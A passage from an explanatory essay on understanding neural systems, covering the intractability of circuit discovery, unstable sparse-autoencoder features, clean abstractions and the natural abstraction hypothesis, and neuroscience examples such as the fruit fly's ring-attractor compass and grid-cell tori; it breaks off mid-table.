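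This takes nine experiments for the worm, and Ramaswamy estimates about 40 for a brain of a hundred billion neurons. The answer is also much less informative. With the order A, C, B, D, E, the behaviour survives the loss of A but fails once C is lost too, so the circuit found is C, B, D and E. The experimenter would not know that B does nothing in it. The order C, D, E, A, B would have led to AB instead.

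### Which questions about networks are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham extended this kind of analysis to the questions people ask about trained networks. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are simple networks of layered units that are also part of most language models. In the table, "intractable" means that, unless P equals NP, no method can answer every case in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

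| Question about a network's output on one input | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can k units or fewer produce the same output on their own? | Intractable |
| Would disabling k units or fewer change the output? | Intractable |
| Do k units or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | Intractable |
| Would the output survive the loss of any k units from a chosen group? | Intractable, but feasible for a small group |
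| Which units respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | Feasible |
| What is one sufficient circuit, and one unit it can't do without? | Feasible |

Keeping the network shallow doesn't help. Neither does accepting an approximate answer to the hard questions about finding the smallest sufficient circuit, such as a circuit a few units too large, or accepting a method that fails in a small share of cases. Adolfi and colleagues ruled out five such relaxations. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (2023), Adolfi and van Rooij had already argued that the task would stay hard, and hard to approximate, even if researchers overcame all their practical obstacles.

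A circuit that works for one input may fail for others. A network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible input combinations, and finding a small circuit that matches the network on all of them is a problem in a class that is probably harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that pass every test on one dataset often turn out to be wrong on others.

The easy questions have their own weakness, because the answers can include irrelevant units. Researchers can find the units that respond to pictures of cats but not dogs by running the pictures through the network and seeing which units respond. Jonas and Kording did something similar with brightness, and the transistors they found had nothing to do with setting it. Similarly, a popular automatic method removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the output barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues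 point out that because this method is fast, it is unlikely to find truly minimal circuits, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. That would explain results that look sensible but still contain units with no function.

All these proofs concern the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but those may not include the networks people actually train. SAT, the problem of whether any setting of many on-off variables satisfies a list of conditions, is also NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large cases of it. Several of the questions about a single input can be translated into SAT, so researchers could use the engineers' programs to answer them. Trained networks may also have structure that makes the questions easier. Adolfi and colleagues say the evidence so far is against this, because existing shortcuts have often found unfaithful circuits.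 But those failures don't rule out better shortcuts.

It also isn't clear that anyone needs to find the smallest circuit. A mechanic can explain how a cash register works without proving that no smaller set of gearwheels could add up the bill. And testing a guess about how a system works may be much easier than finding the explanation by search, as Jonas and Kording say of theories of the brain.

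### When several explanations fit

A proposed explanation that passes its tests may have rivals that would pass them too. For example, one kind of logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both its input voltages are high. The gate computes "and" if high stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low stands for "true", because the output is low whenever at least one input is low. In a whole computer, the screen and keyboard settle what the outermost signals stand for, but nothing so obvious settles what the signals in between stand for.

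In 2025 researchers looked for this problem in networks trained on simple logical functions and found it at each stage. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

- Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly.
- A single circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several different algorithms matched the network's inner workings.
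- A single algorithm could match several different parts of the network's activations.

The test of whether an algorithm matched the system's inner workings was demanding. Researchers copy an internal value from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. More than one algorithm got every prediction right.

Some of this variety is harmless. Two accounts that differ only in whether high means true are like Davidson's two temperature scales. If two circuits in one network are both real, as AB and CDE are, the full explanation has to mention both. The variety is troubling when accounts disagree about what would happen after a change nobody has tried. Someone who wants only to predict and control the network could use whichever account works best, at least until such a case comes up, but finding out how the network works requires further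 tests. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports the same difficulty in language models, where researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour depending on how they do the analysis.

The same problem arises with features, which researchers find using sparse autoencoders. These start from random numbers, so two trained on the same data can give different lists of features. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on AI safety, often fewer than half the features stay the same, though common and clear ones tend to. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found that the share fell as the lists got longer, from 91.8 per cent for 512 features to 87.0 per cent for 4,096 and 54.5 per cent for 32,768. The longest lists still had the most features in common, nearly 18,000, so a longer list adds reproducible features along with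 many doubtful ones.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. They counted two features as the same if the cosine of the angle between their directions was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, but many features reappeared in nearly all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

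The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones. They tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often responded to phrases and meanings. Removing unstable features also did far less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

The unstable features were not just noise, however. Taken together, they covered much the same subspace, or set of combined directions, in every run. Three dimensions are enough to show how this can happen. Let one run find the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another find

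(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3.

The largest cosine between a feature in the first list and one in the second is 2/3, just under 0.7, so by the rule no feature has reappeared. Yet either list can describe any point in the space, so the two runs differ only in the axes they use for the same space.

This is reassuring only up to a point, because the subspace of the unstable features had an effective size of about 60 per cent of the available dimensions, which is too large a region for anyone to say what it represents. A researcher who reports that one unstable feature stands for sarcasm, for example, may be describing an accident of the random start. A convincing label doesn't rule this out, since Gerasimov and colleagues cite an experiment in which features from an untrained network, whose weights were still random, also received plausible explanations.

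### From a readable signal to a mechanism

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps from an observation to a mechanism, because a result can look right and still mean little. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, where researchers made the same mistakes earlier. Every step depends on how the measurements are made, and researchers should treat even their choice of what to study, whether single neurons, features or whole populations, as a hypothesis.

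Information can be decodable, meaning that a researcher can read it off a system's activity, even if the system doesn't use it. When people look at pictures, for example, researchers can decode the kind of object they are seeing from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people will classify the object. To show that the system uses the information, a researcher has to remove or change it and see whether later steps change accordingly.

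Even then she knows only that the part matters, not what it does. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. Someone who had done only the first experiment would probably conclude that the region produces the song. Hu and colleagues explain the difference by proposing that sudden silencing disrupts other circuits. In language models, removing a part can make it look less important than it is, because later parts of the network sometimes compensate. To establish a part's role, researchers therefore need to say what operation they think it performs and predict which later signals should change, when, and which should not.

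The last step is to work out how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, the activity of neurons in an area at the front of the cortex, on both sides of the brain, predicted the coming movement. Each side might have sustained this activity alone, the two might have been backups for each other, or each might have needed the other. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly returned to normal afterwards. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either side could sustain the activity, and the connection between them let the intact side restore the other.

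Hu and colleagues then return to what to study, and ask which parts of the account stay the same in other networks or conditions. Circuits in language models sometimes carry out the same algorithm after training has changed which components are involved, just as the subspaces in Gerasimov's experiment lasted longer than the individual features. An account at the stable level is a better candidate for the explanation. These steps are advice, though, and Hu and colleagues have not shown that following them leads to the right answer, which the 6502 would be a good system for testing.

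The mouse experiment also shows how a theory can shorten the search. The experimenters had three possibilities in mind and chose two interventions that would tell them apart, so they did not have to silence every set of neurons. If each experiment eliminated half the remaining possibilities, ten experiments would be enough to choose among a thousand, however many neurons the animal had. Ramaswamy's proofs don't rule this out, since they concern methods that must work for every possible circuit. But experiments of this kind can only choose among explanations that somebody has already thought of, and if the right one is missing, a wrong one may pass every test.

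## What a clean abstraction is and why neural systems might have one

People are more likely to think of the right explanation for a system if it has a level at which most details don't matter. Engineers designing a processor ignore individual electrons and follow the voltages, and for most purposes they ignore the exact voltages too and follow ones and zeros. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023) use this example in *Natural Abstractions* to explain that an abstraction throws away most of the information about a system and keeps what matters for certain predictions.

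Almost every abstraction leaks to some extent. We can call one clean if it passes three tests.

1. It predicts well. Someone who has only the summary does nearly as well as someone who has every detail.
2. It fails rarely, and its users can say beforehand where it will fail.
3. It is much shorter than the full description.

Jenner and colleagues treat an abstraction as a function f that turns the full state of a system, x, into a summary f(x). Whether the summary is clean depends on what someone wants to predict from it, so the same f can be clean for one purpose and useless for another.

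### Gates, gases and stereotypes

Logic gates pass all three tests. In one common family of chips, a gate reads any input below 0.8 volts as a 0 and any input above 2 volts as a 1. Its output for a 0 is at most 0.4 volts. Even if interference adds another 0.4 volts, the next gate still reads a 0 and sends a fresh signal, so small errors don't build up. The abstraction fails if an input stays between 0.8 and 2 volts, or if the clock runs too fast for the voltages to settle. The manufacturer prints these limits in the data sheet.

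Gas pressure is also a good abstraction. Squeezing a litre of air into half the space doubles the pressure, if the temperature stays the same. The rule fails when the gas is very dense, because the molecules' size and attraction to one another begin to matter. It also can't be used to follow a single molecule.

A stereotype about a person is usually short and leaky. Suppose 60 per cent of accountants in a town dislike parties, compared with 50 per cent of everyone else. Someone who assumes that every accountant there dislikes parties will be wrong about 40 per cent of them, and the stereotype doesn't indicate which ones. "Ruth is a vegetarian" is just as short but much cleaner. It predicts that she will order a dish without meat in almost any restaurant, and her friends can guess where it will fail, for instance when she doesn't know that a dessert contains gelatine.

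Dennett's test for a real pattern is easier to pass than these three. His black bars are still a real pattern with a quarter of the dots flipped, but as an abstraction they fail at one dot in four on average, and nobody can predict which ones.

### Two watchmakers

The brain might have a clean abstraction despite its complexity. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a reason to expect that many complex systems divide into parts that people can study separately. He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by telephone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when the telephone rings he loses only the unit he is working on.

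Let p be the chance of an interruption while either man adds a part. To add n parts in a row without interruption takes, on average,

((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

tries at adding a part. If p is 0.01, Hora needs about 10.6 tries for a unit of ten. Each watch requires 111 such units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), which comes to about 1,174 tries. Tempus has to add 1,000 parts in a row, and this takes him about 2.3 million tries. At ten seconds a try, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs 268 days without sleep.

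Tempus is therefore about 2,000 times slower. Simon estimated about 4,000, because he counted five parts' worth of work for every unit that Hora starts, though a finished unit takes ten. He didn't think anyone should take the number seriously, and it depends heavily on how often the telephone rings. With one interruption per thousand parts, Tempus would take only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

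Simon drew a lesson for evolution. Complex things can arise much faster if they are made of simpler things that are already stable, so most of the complex things we find should be built this way. In such systems the parts of each unit usually affect one another strongly, while the units affect one another weakly. Simon called this near-decomposability, and said that it has two consequences:

- In the short run, each unit behaves almost independently of the others.
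- In the long run, each unit depends on the others only through some total or average.

He illustrated this with a building that loses no heat to the outside. The walls between its rooms insulate fairly well, but thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 10 and 20 °C and another has two at 24 and 30 °C. A few hours later, the first room is at about 15 °C throughout and the second at about 27 °C. After several days, the whole building is close to 21 °C. Except in the first few hours, one thermometer in each room is enough to follow these changes. The room temperatures are a clean abstraction, and anyone who knows the building can say when one temperature won't describe a whole room, such as just after someone turns on a heater in one cubicle.

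Simon saw that brains are a difficult case because nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific effects over long distances. Cells that lie side by side may not form a unit, so researchers have to find the units by working out which cells affect which. Even then, weak links between units may matter. Paul Cilliers, in his introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, calls Simon's assumption "a little optimistic", because the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in general. For example, if a neuron is just short of firing, a very faint signal from a distant region can make it fire.

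Simon also raised a doubt about his own evidence, since complex systems without any hierarchy might largely escape our notice because following them would take more memory and calculation than we have. He left open how far we understand the world because it is hierarchic, and how far it looks hierarchic because we miss the parts that are not.

### Parts that can change separately

Another of Simon's examples is about improvement. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if each dial clicks at the right setting, he can set them one at a time and will need only about 500.

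Natural selection should similarly work better on bodies whose parts can change separately. Suppose a mutation improves one organ but has a 1 per cent chance of harming each other organ or process connected to it. The mutation has a 95 per cent chance of doing no harm if the organ has five connections, but less than a 1 per cent chance if it has 500. Biologists call this separation of parts modularity. Callebaut (2007) takes Simon's work to predict that organisms develop as hierarchies of units that can change independently.

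This argument is weaker for trained networks. Mutations occur regardless of whether they help, but a training procedure calculates which way to change every weight at once, so it can adjust thousands of connected weights together. A half-trained network also doesn't fall apart like Tempus's watch when training stops. Long nerve fibres take up space and energy, but distance doesn't matter in an artificial network, so a single function can be spread thinly over a whole layer.

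Training might still encourage some order. Each part of a network changes while other parts are learning to use its output, so it seems plausible that the parts learn faster if they share a common format. But a format that works well for the rest of the network may not be easy for people to understand.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Simon's argument is about how systems get built. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI safety researcher John Wentworth starts instead from what can be known about a system from a distance. His hypothesis has three parts.

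- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains the information that matters far away.
- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many different kinds of cognitive system learn roughly the same summaries.

If a patch of metal on a turning gear is 2 centimetres from the axle and moves at 10 centimetres a second, a patch 4 centimetres out moves at 20. Dividing speed by distance gives 5 in both cases, so anyone can work out how fast the gear is turning from either patch. The jiggling of one atom, however, has no detectable effect on the other side of the gear. Wentworth expects minds to pick up information that is available in many places at once, like the gear's rotation, and to ignore information that isn't, like the atom's jiggling. Similarly, a mouse running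 from a cat has to know where the cat is and which way it is going, but the movements of the cat's individual hairs have no effect that the mouse could predict.

Noise explains why so little survives over a distance. Suppose that people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each has a 10 per cent chance of reversing it. After 20 people, the message is right with probability

½ + ½ × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.506,

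barely better than a coin toss. If everyone passes it on perfectly, it survives however long the line is. Wentworth's telephone theorem makes this general. In a chain where each stage depends only on the one before, whatever information survives in the long run must be information that the stages pass on almost perfectly.

Jenner and colleagues divide the claim of convergence into four, since some could be true and others false.

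1. Most cognitive systems draw on the same small stock of abstractions.
2. The items in this stock are fairly distinct. A system may keep track of a gear's speed or its temperature, but not an arbitrary blend such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature.
3. Any general-purpose system can learn all of them, as someone who has never seen snow learns the concept after a few examples.
4. Humans and trained networks both use them.

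They separate these claims from Wentworth's proposal that natural abstractions consist of information available from many parts of a system. One could accept that minds converge and still reject his mathematics. The third claim matters most for whether a machine could have alien concepts. If it is true, people could learn any natural abstraction a machine uses, unless the abstraction is too detailed for a human brain to handle.

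Wentworth argues in a set of slides that something like abstractability must hold quite often, or science would not work as it does. This is a fair point, but Simon's doubt applies, because scientists mostly report systems for which they found a good summary, and we can't infer from those successes how many systems have none. The evidence on convergence is also mixed, since separately trained networks sometimes learn similar representations and sometimes different ones.

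### What the theorems leave out

Jenner and colleagues find the hypothesis broadly plausible, largely because of examples like the gear, but they warn that the theorems are not much evidence for it. When they wrote, no theorem had shown that different systems converge, that abstractions are distinct, or that the summaries are small. They also note that Wentworth had run no major test nearly two years after announcing his plan for experiments.

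One of their criticisms is that Wentworth's theorems measure how much information a system contains, but not how hard it is to extract. Encrypting a message loses none of its information, but the result is useless to anyone without the key. Two systems could likewise contain the same information about trees while neither could use the other's version. The theorems therefore can't guarantee that people would recognise their own concepts inside a network.

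Another objection is that redundancy depends on the choice of variables. Suppose two particles are either both near +1 or both near −1. The position of either one reveals roughly where the other is, so that information is available in two places. But we could equally well describe the pair by their midpoint and the distance between them. Then only the midpoint reveals which side they are on, and the redundancy is gone, even though the particles haven't changed. A defender can answer that physical things mainly affect their neighbours, which makes some descriptions more natural than others. This answer works well for gears, but less well for an artificial neural network, where every unit in a layer may connect to every unit in the next, so that no unit has neighbours in the relevant sense.

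The telephone theorem also describes only what remains after an unlimited distance. A gear's speed matters to someone standing beside it but makes no difference in another galaxy, so by that standard it would hardly count as an abstraction. Most abstractions people care about matter at intermediate distances, which the theorem does not cover.

Wentworth's later work strengthens the case for convergence. *Natural Latents* (2025) sets out conditions that guarantee one observer can translate a concept into another's terms. Suppose we toss a bent coin 2,000 times. Once we know that it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the first thousand tosses can't help us predict the second thousand. We can also estimate that rate quite accurately from either thousand alone. A hidden quantity that meets both conditions is a natural latent, and the coin's bias very nearly qualifies. Any other observer who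 can explain why the two halves resemble each other must have information that determines the bias, even if she describes it in different terms.

According to *Natural Latents*, these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee translation. The paper also gives an intuitive argument that many systems will tend to represent natural latents. A system that can pass along only a little information should favour the smallest summary that connects its observations, and one that can't rely on any single input should favour what it can recover from several. Where a natural latent exists, it fits both descriptions. How often one exists is still an empirical question. The guarantee also covers translation only in principle, since the observers still have to work out which of their terms correspond.

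Even if Wentworth's argument succeeded completely, it would not be enough to understand a neural system, because it is mainly about the concepts that the system has of the world. Understanding the system also requires a clean description of the system itself. A network might have an ordinary concept of a tree but apply it in a very tangled way. Abstractability could apply to the network too, since it is a physical system. But a distant observer of a brain or network mostly sees its behaviour, so a summary of the system might resemble a list of beliefs and habits more than a circuit diagram.

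### Performance without legibility

Nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for being easy to understand. Training repeatedly changes each weight w by the rule

new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as w increases, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a tangled method and a tidy one give the same loss, the rule has no reason to prefer the tidy one. Natural selection is equally indifferent, since it favours animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not anatomists can follow how they work.

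This is a good reason not to count on legibility, but it doesn't show that legibility is rare. Some tasks require a simple organisation in any system that performs them. Natural selection never rewarded hearts for being easy to understand, but "the heart is a pump" is still a clean abstraction, because moving blood in one direction takes chambers and valves.

A more specific worry is that one part may do many jobs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that single units in networks often have no one clear role, and that many researchers now think networks store features "in superposition", as nearly perpendicular directions spread over many units. A small example shows how a network can fit in more features than it has units. Let two units represent three features, A, B and C, by the directions

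(1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2).

When several features are present, the network adds their directions. A later step reads each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding up the products.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| A and B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

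If the later step ignores negative readings, it reads a feature perfectly when that feature occurs alone. When two occur together, it reads each at half strength, and when all three do, it detects none of them. But if each feature is present in 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together in only about 0.7 per cent of inputs, so the network gains a feature with few errors.

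The first unit doesn't stand for any single feature, since all three affect it. The three directions, though, are a fairly clean abstraction, because they fail rarely and in cases we can list. So reuse makes single units hard to interpret, but it doesn't rule out a clean description at some other level. The interference is much harder to list in a large network with many thousands of overlapping features.

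### How leaky is too leaky

AI safety researchers disagree about whether large networks have any clean abstractions above the level of directions and simple functions of them. One such function strengthens the direction for "Paris" when those for "France" and "capital" are both strong. Sceptics accept that this level gives a reasonable description, but they think every higher-level description is extremely leaky. They also think it is very hard to understand a whole network by building up from such small pieces. The task is harder still when researchers have explained the pieces badly.

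Small errors in a description can compound. If it gets each of 100 successive steps right 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole chain right only 37 per cent of the time. Logic gates avoid this by restoring the signal at every step, but nothing guarantees that a network does so. The sceptics accept that understanding the low level could help a good deal with the higher ones, but they think it would take further concepts, as nobody could predict a computer's behaviour from a short note about each transistor.

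Their opponents reply that the claim is false of people, animals, companies and markets. We have abstractions for all of these that let us predict their behavior and sometimes change it. The opponents would be very surprised if an artificial system with general intelligence had none.

The two sides mean different things by a "leaky" abstraction. The sceptics want an abstraction that accurately predicts all of a system's behaviour, and they doubt that people or markets have one either. They accept that there are good abstractions above atoms and above chemicals, but they aren't sure there is a very good one above neurons. Their opponents answer that accuracy is a matter of degree. Even a description of a network in terms of directions misses tiny rounding errors, and any version that a person could follow would miss far more. They would give up accuracy in familiar cases to get better predictions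 in new ones, especially about which new situations could be dangerous. They think we can make such predictions about people and animals, but that directions alone don't let us make them about networks.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what standard an abstraction should meet. Both sides could agree that "a cornered dog may bite" is useful and that it leaves out most of what dogs do. In terms of the three tests, the sceptics want failures to be very rare across all behaviour, while their opponents care more about knowing where the dangerous failures will occur.

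One remaining factual disagreement is whether advanced AI systems will have traits as stable as a dog's fear, which would let us predict what they do in situations unlike any we have seen. Our ability to predict other people gives some reason to think they will, but people have had thousands of years to study one another, and each can use their own similar brain as a guide. Markets are a less encouraging example, since most economists failed to foresee the financial crisis of 2008. An abstraction that works in ordinary years but fails in a crash doesn't provide what the optimists want, which is prediction in unfamiliar situations.

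Another question is whether anyone could find the good abstractions by starting from the small parts. People developed the concepts of belief and desire by watching and talking to one another, not by studying neurons. A network might likewise have a fairly clean high-level description in terms of its goals and a fairly clean low-level one in terms of its directions, with only leaky descriptions in between. Useful abstractions would then exist, as the optimists claim, but researchers couldn't assemble them from the small parts, as the sceptics argue.

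### Simplifications and the people who make them

If the best description depends on what someone wants to predict, it may be a mistake to look for a single correct one. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that a network has "One True Decomposition". When researchers use sparse autoencoders to produce a longer list of features, one feature often splits into several, as "dog" might split into breeds. Anyone who expects one true list would see this as a failure, but Williams and colleagues compare it to biology, where one scientist may study an organ and another the molecules in its cells without either being wrong. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

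Chirimuuta takes a stronger position in her 2024 book *The Brain Abstracted*. According to *Mazviita Chirimuuta’s The Brain Abstracted* (Burnston, 2024), she thinks the brain is too complicated to describe literally, because no two neurons are exactly alike and the connections keep changing. Neuroscientists have to simplify the brain itself as well as their theories, for instance by studying it under anaesthesia or cut off from the animal's normal life. She compares this to exploring an object by touch and calls her view haptic realism. The brain is real, but the patterns scientists find in it depend partly on how they handle it and what they want to do with it. A model's success therefore doesn't show that the brain is organised as the model describes.

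She supports this with examples from history. Early in the twentieth century, many scientists hoped to explain all behaviour as combinations of simple reflexes. Critics objected that spinal cord reactions could not account for what a whole animal does. Later researchers described the early visual system as a set of cells with fixed preferences, and critics complained that the evidence came mainly from anaesthetised or inactive animals. In each case the simplification suited a particular way of working, and other scientists eventually replaced it with a different simplification.

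Burnston admires the book but thinks it makes these frameworks too rigid, because ideas about the brain also develop and combine. The old theory of reflexes, for example, contributed to modern theories of learning from reward. Scientists who look for mechanisms need not assume fixed, separate parts, because a system can be divisible into parts only to some degree, and in different ways in different circumstances. He also points out that she makes unqualified claims, such as that the real brain could not be a computer. On her own view, she could make such a claim only from within another framework.

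A realist can accept much of what Chirimuuta says about aims, as Simon's building illustrates. Someone who wants to know how the temperature changes over the next few days needs a thermometer in each room, while someone interested in the next ten minutes needs one in each cubicle. Which description they should use depends on their purpose. But one thermometer per room is enough only because of a fact about the building, which is that the walls between rooms insulate better than the partitions between cubicles. If someone knocked down the walls and thickened the partitions, the same simplification would fail, however well it suited the investigator. Experiments have to determine whether a brain has anything like those walls, and where.

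## What has been found in brains

The clearest case so far comes from the fruit fly. A fly keeps track of which way it is facing with a patch of activity that moves around a ring of neurons like a compass needle. This description is simple enough to learn in a minute, and experimenters have tested almost every part of it.

### The fly's compass

Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman published the first recordings of the compass in 2015. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes their method. They held a fly's head still under a microscope while the fly walked on a foam ball floating on air. Lights around the fly showed a scene, which moved as the fly turned the ball. A protein inside the compass neurons glowed when the neurons were active. These neurons have fibres in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure divided into 16 wedges.

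Only one group of neighbouring wedges lit up at a time, and this "bump" moved round the doughnut as the fly turned. It was about 82° wide when the fly saw a single bar, according to *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion*. The bump also followed the fly's turns in the dark, so it can't simply be a picture of what the fly sees.

Theorists had described a network that could do this, called a ring attractor, long before anyone saw one. It works as follows.

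1. Each neuron has a preferred direction. It excites neurons with similar preferences and inhibits the rest.
2. Active neighbours therefore keep one another going and silence the rest of the ring. One bump survives, even without any input.
3. The connections depend only on the angle between two preferences, so the bump is equally stable anywhere on the ring. Its position can serve as a memory of the fly's heading.
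4. Two sets of "shift" neurons receive a copy of the bump, together with a signal about how fast the fly is turning. One set is more active in left turns and the other in right turns. Their fibres return to the ring slightly to one side of the bump.
5. When the fly turns left, the set for left turns excites the neurons on one side of the bump, and the bump moves that way. When the fly stops, the two sets balance and the bump stays put.

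Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, use a simple model in which the connection between neurons with preferred directions θⱼ and θₖ is

W = J_I + J_E cos(θⱼ − θₖ).

J_E is positive and J_I is negative. For example, with J_E = 6 and J_I = −4, neurons 22.5° apart excite each other with a strength of about 1.5. Neurons 90° apart inhibit each other with a strength of 4, and neurons on opposite sides of the ring inhibit each other with a strength of 10.

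The ring might produce the bump that follows the fly, or the compass neurons might be copying it from somewhere else. To test this, Kim, Rouault and colleagues, in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain* (2017), gave the compass neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser could excite any part of the ring. When they aimed the laser away from the bump, a new bump formed there and the old one faded away. After they switched the laser off, the artificial bump settled to a natural size. It then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring, whereas it should sometimes have jumped to a distant place if the neurons had merely been competing for a single winner. In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called this the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor.

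The shift neurons also behave as the theory requires. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, recorded from both sets while ten flies walked in the dark. The difference in activity between the sets had an average correlation of 0.65 with the fly's turning speed. In 12 cells recorded one at a time, fast turns in the preferred direction produced on average 5.6 more spikes a second than fast turns the other way. The fibres have the sideways offset the theory needs, and blocking the shift neurons' output affected the compass neurons' activity.

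The ring's small size was a puzzle because theory held that a bump could rest anywhere only if the ring had a huge number of neurons. In a small ring, the bump should slide into one of a few positions whenever the fly stands still, and slow turns should fail to move it. Noorman and colleagues looked for these faults in flies walking in the dark and found no sign of them in several. They then proved that a bump can rest anywhere in even a very small ring if the excitation has exactly the right strength.

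They illustrate this with six neurons, 60° apart. Suppose the three with preferred directions of −60°, 0° and 60° are active, and something nudges the bump slightly sideways. The connections feed the nudge back, multiplied by

(J_E / 6) × (sin² 60° + sin² 0° + sin² 60°) = J_E / 4.

If J_E is 3, this factor is 0.75, so the nudge dies away and the bump slides back. If J_E is 4, the factor is exactly 1 and the bump stays where the nudge left it, but noise or a small error in tuning stops it from staying there. Simulated versions of the circuit produce a bump over a wide range of settings, so a fly needs the fine tuning only to let its bump move freely.

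The account of the fly's compass meets nearly every criterion for understanding. Researchers can predict where the bump will go, move it with a laser, and say what would happen if the shift neurons stopped firing. They know the main parts, and the whole account fits in a few sentences. Both its steps and its output match those in the fly.

They also know some of the cases where it fails. When Kim and colleagues' flies flew on a tether in the dark, the bump persisted but mostly didn't follow their turns, perhaps because a tethered fly's balance organs can't sense rotation. The bump's strength also changed at times for unknown reasons. A compass is only part of navigation. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* notes that flies need the bump to hold a steady course in an arbitrary direction. But the bump doesn't determine where they want to go.

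### A torus in the rat

Rats and mice also have neurons that respond to the direction of the head, but Noorman and colleagues point out that nobody has yet been able to measure how these neurons connect. The best evidence for an attractor in mammals comes from grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. A grid cell fires at many places in a room, which form a pattern like the corners of triangular floor tiles. Cells in the same group, or module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation, but the patterns are shifted relative to one another.

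Some places therefore produce the same activity in a module. If the pattern repeats every 50 centimetres, every cell in the module returns to its earlier activity when the rat walks 50 centimetres along one of the pattern's axes. So the module records only the rat's position within a tile that repeats across the floor. A rat that leaves the tile at one edge enters it again at the opposite edge, as in some old video games. Joining one pair of opposite edges turns the tile into a tube, and joining the ends of the tube makes a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

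Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022), in *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, looked for this shape in recordings of many hundreds of grid cells in rats. If a module has a hundred recorded cells, its activity at any moment is a point in a space of a hundred dimensions. The researchers imagined a ball growing around each point and counted the holes in the shape that the balls formed. As the balls grow, accidental gaps close sooner than real holes. The lasting holes in the recordings matched those of a torus, which has two separate loops, one around the central hole and one around the tube, and a single hollow inside.

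Any cells with regular grid patterns would produce a torus while the rats explored a room. But the torus persisted while the rats slept, and each cell kept its position on it. The connections between the cells therefore probably constrain their activity to this shape.

Two numbers summarise most of the joint activity of a hundred cells. The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than in the fly, because Gardner and colleagues had no map of the connections and did not move the activity to a chosen point on the torus, as Kim and colleagues had done with the fly's bump.

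### Neurons without a single job

Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning and short-term memory, are not as easy to label as compass neurons and grid cells. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Rigotti, Barak and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw two different pictures from a set of four, one after the other, and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The twelve possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

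Many neurons responded to particular combinations. For example, a neuron might fire strongly for a picture of a flower, but only if the flower came second and the monkey would have to reproduce the sequence.

Mixing makes single neurons hard to interpret, but it is useful. Suppose neuron A fires if the picture is a flower, and neuron B fires if the picture came second. A third neuron has to fire only if exactly one of these is true. If it fires when a weighted sum of A and B passes a threshold, no weights will work, because if A and B are each enough to make it fire, both together will also make it fire. But if it also gets input from a mixed neuron, C, that fires only for a flower in second place, the sum A + B − 2C gives the right answer.

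| Flower? | Second? | A | B | C | A + B − 2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
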